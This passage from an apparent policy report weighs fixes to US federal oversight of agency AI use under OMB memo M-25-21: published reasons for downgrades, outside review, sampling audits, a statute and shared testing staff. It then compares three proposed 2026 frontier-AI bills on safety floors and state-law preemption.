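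### Repairs to M-25-21

Legal scholars who have studied divided authority are wary of fixing a patchwork by moving all AI decisions to one new office. Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems that divided authority creates, and recommend coordination tools instead, such as requirements that agencies consult each other, formal agreements between them and joint rules like the Common Rule. In a report for a federal advisory body (Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*), they object only to the kinds of divided authority that cause problems for governance.

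Most policymaking that involves several agencies is voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Voluntary coordination works when each agency needs something from the others. But an agency that wants to launch a fraud detector needs nothing from another agency that might object, so the repairs below would mostly have to be compulsory.

#### Published reasons for every downgrade

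OMB could extend the duty to publish a justification to any tool that loses the high-impact label, whatever the reason. It could also require agencies to include the facts behind the decision and bar them from deleting their earlier answers about safeguards. Following the Common Rule's timing, it could have agencies publish the justification before they rely on removing the label.

This would take little staff time. Agencies recorded only 110 downgrades of presumed uses for 2025, and an official who has thought through a downgrade should be able to write a page on it in a few hours. The main objection is that officials will write boilerplate, especially since they can copy OPM's model wording. Police agencies would also argue that disclosing how they find suspects helps the suspects. But even boilerplate is useful to auditors, because it commits the agency to a factual statement they can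 check later.

#### A second opinion from outside the agency

A stronger fix would have someone outside the agency confirm each decision to remove a tool's high-impact label. Congress and the White House can give this reviewer anything from an advisory role the agency can ignore to a veto. A middle option keeps the label in place until the reviewer agrees or a deadline passes. In dam licensing, wildlife agencies' comments seem to have changed FERC's decisions, which suggests that even advice short of a veto can matter.

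If reviewing each of the 110 downgrades took 40 hours, the work would total 4,400 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Delay is the larger problem, especially if agencies start submitting every doubtful case to protect themselves.

The best objection is that the reviewer would know too little about how each office works, and would have to visit or rely on the agency's account. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, also raises the concern that coordination imposed by statute can blur who is responsible for a decision and weaken the president's control over agencies. If a reviewer at another department approved a downgrade and the tool then harmed people, each agency could blame the other.

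Choosing a reviewer is also difficult. OMB may have a conflict of interest because it is promoting AI adoption. Officials borrowed from other agencies would be cheaper, but they might be lenient with colleagues who will later review their tools. A small panel modeled on the Common Rule's institutional review boards, with at least one member from outside government, would reduce that risk but slow the process. A 30-day deadline would limit the delay, and the reviewer could concentrate on tools used for policing, benefits and medical care.

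#### Sampling audits

A random audit can find tools that an agency should have presumed high-impact but did not, which a review of downgrades would miss. HHS listed 445 of its 447 uses for 2025 as something other than high-impact. If 5 percent of those labels were wrong, or about 22 tools, an auditor who checked 59 of the 445 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.95^59, or 5 percent.

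The same method could estimate the government-wide error rate, which nobody knows. Agencies did not label 3,166 of their 3,611 uses high-impact. Suppose auditors examined 300 of these and judged 15 to be mislabeled, again 5 percent. The government would then probably have between about 80 and 240 mislabeled uses. At 20 hours each, the audit would take 6,000 hours, or a little more than three auditors working for a year. Inspectors general already do yearly security reviews and could add AI questions to them.

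But auditors can only sample what is on the list, and SBA's fraud tool was missing from its inventory, so they would also need to compare inventories with contract records. Under FISMA, agencies can receive bad ratings year after year without much consequence. Auditors' independence is not guaranteed either. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, and a federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate them. A sampling audit is therefore better at measuring the problem than at stopping it, though agencies might be more careful if they knew an auditor could pick any of their tools.

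#### A statute

Congress could put the basic duties into law so a new administration could not remove them by memo. It would not have to write the technical details. FISMA gives agencies a permanent security duty and leaves NIST to update the security controls as threats change. A similar AI law could specify who decides which uses are covered, what agencies must publish and when they must stop using a tool, and leave the seven practices to OMB or NIST. It could also give people a narrow right to sue over duties that are easy to verify, such as publishing a waiver.

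One drawback would be litigation. After *Loper Bright*, judges would settle the meaning of any phrase like "principal basis" in the statute. That would give agencies a single reading, but a bad one could last for years. Congress is also slow to correct its own mistakes, and has never closed the gap in the Privacy Act's coverage that its commission pointed out in 1977.

A more basic objection is that a statute does not make agencies comply. SBA published its first use case inventory more than three years after Congress required one. A statute mainly makes requirements more durable, and it lets courts act if Congress allows people to sue. Agencies would still fall short if they lacked staff or if the White House did not care whether they complied.

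#### Shared staff for small agencies

Small agencies need staff to do this work. The Biden administration brought at least 200 AI specialists and related experts into government, Langevin reports, but many have since left. The Office of Personnel Management now emphasizes programs such as TechForce, which hires people early in their careers for two-year terms. A recruit at a benefits office might spend much of the first year learning how the office works, with little more than a year left to use that knowledge.

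A permanent team could instead test tools for agencies that have only a few. Ten specialists at $200,000 each, including benefits and overhead, would cost $2 million a year, about the combined amount that seven or eight agencies would request for their Chief AI Officers' offices at the 2025 average. The government already does something similar for cloud computing through its FedRAMP program, in which a service goes through one security assessment and other agencies can reuse the results. The General Services Administration could do the same for the general-purpose models it offers agencies through USAi.gov, although it would then be testing products that it also encourages agencies to adopt.

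Testing a product, however, does not cover how an agency uses it. Veterans Affairs has a program called REACH VET that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide so clinicians can contact them. Langevin notes that the model's data includes race. A central tester would know to check whether the model misses more veterans of one race than another, but a clinician is more likely to know whether hospital calls reach the veterans it flags and what happens to those the calls do not reach. Small agencies might also treat the shared team's approval as the end of their responsibility. Shared staff would work best if they ran the tests while the agency still had to explain how its employees use the results.

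### Floors in the 2026 bills

Congress is considering minimum standards for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three is law, and their minimum standards are quite different.

| Proposal | What would be the minimum | Who tests the models |
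|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Its content comes closest to a safety floor, because the government would set the standard and do the testing. The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside scrutiny and on the government's power to step in, so companies could meet very different standards without breaking the law.

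None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would be floors in the same sense as HIPAA. Earlier drafts would have overridden state laws. A June proposal from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their original FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for advanced models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. A September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

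A single national rule is reasonable because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state. But if Congress sets a weak standard and also overrides state laws, only Congress can correct it.

The bills would do little for someone whose application a federal agency rejects with the help of AI. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still misread résumés, and many of the tools agencies use are much simpler than the models the bills cover. Stronger state laws generally would not apply to that agency either.
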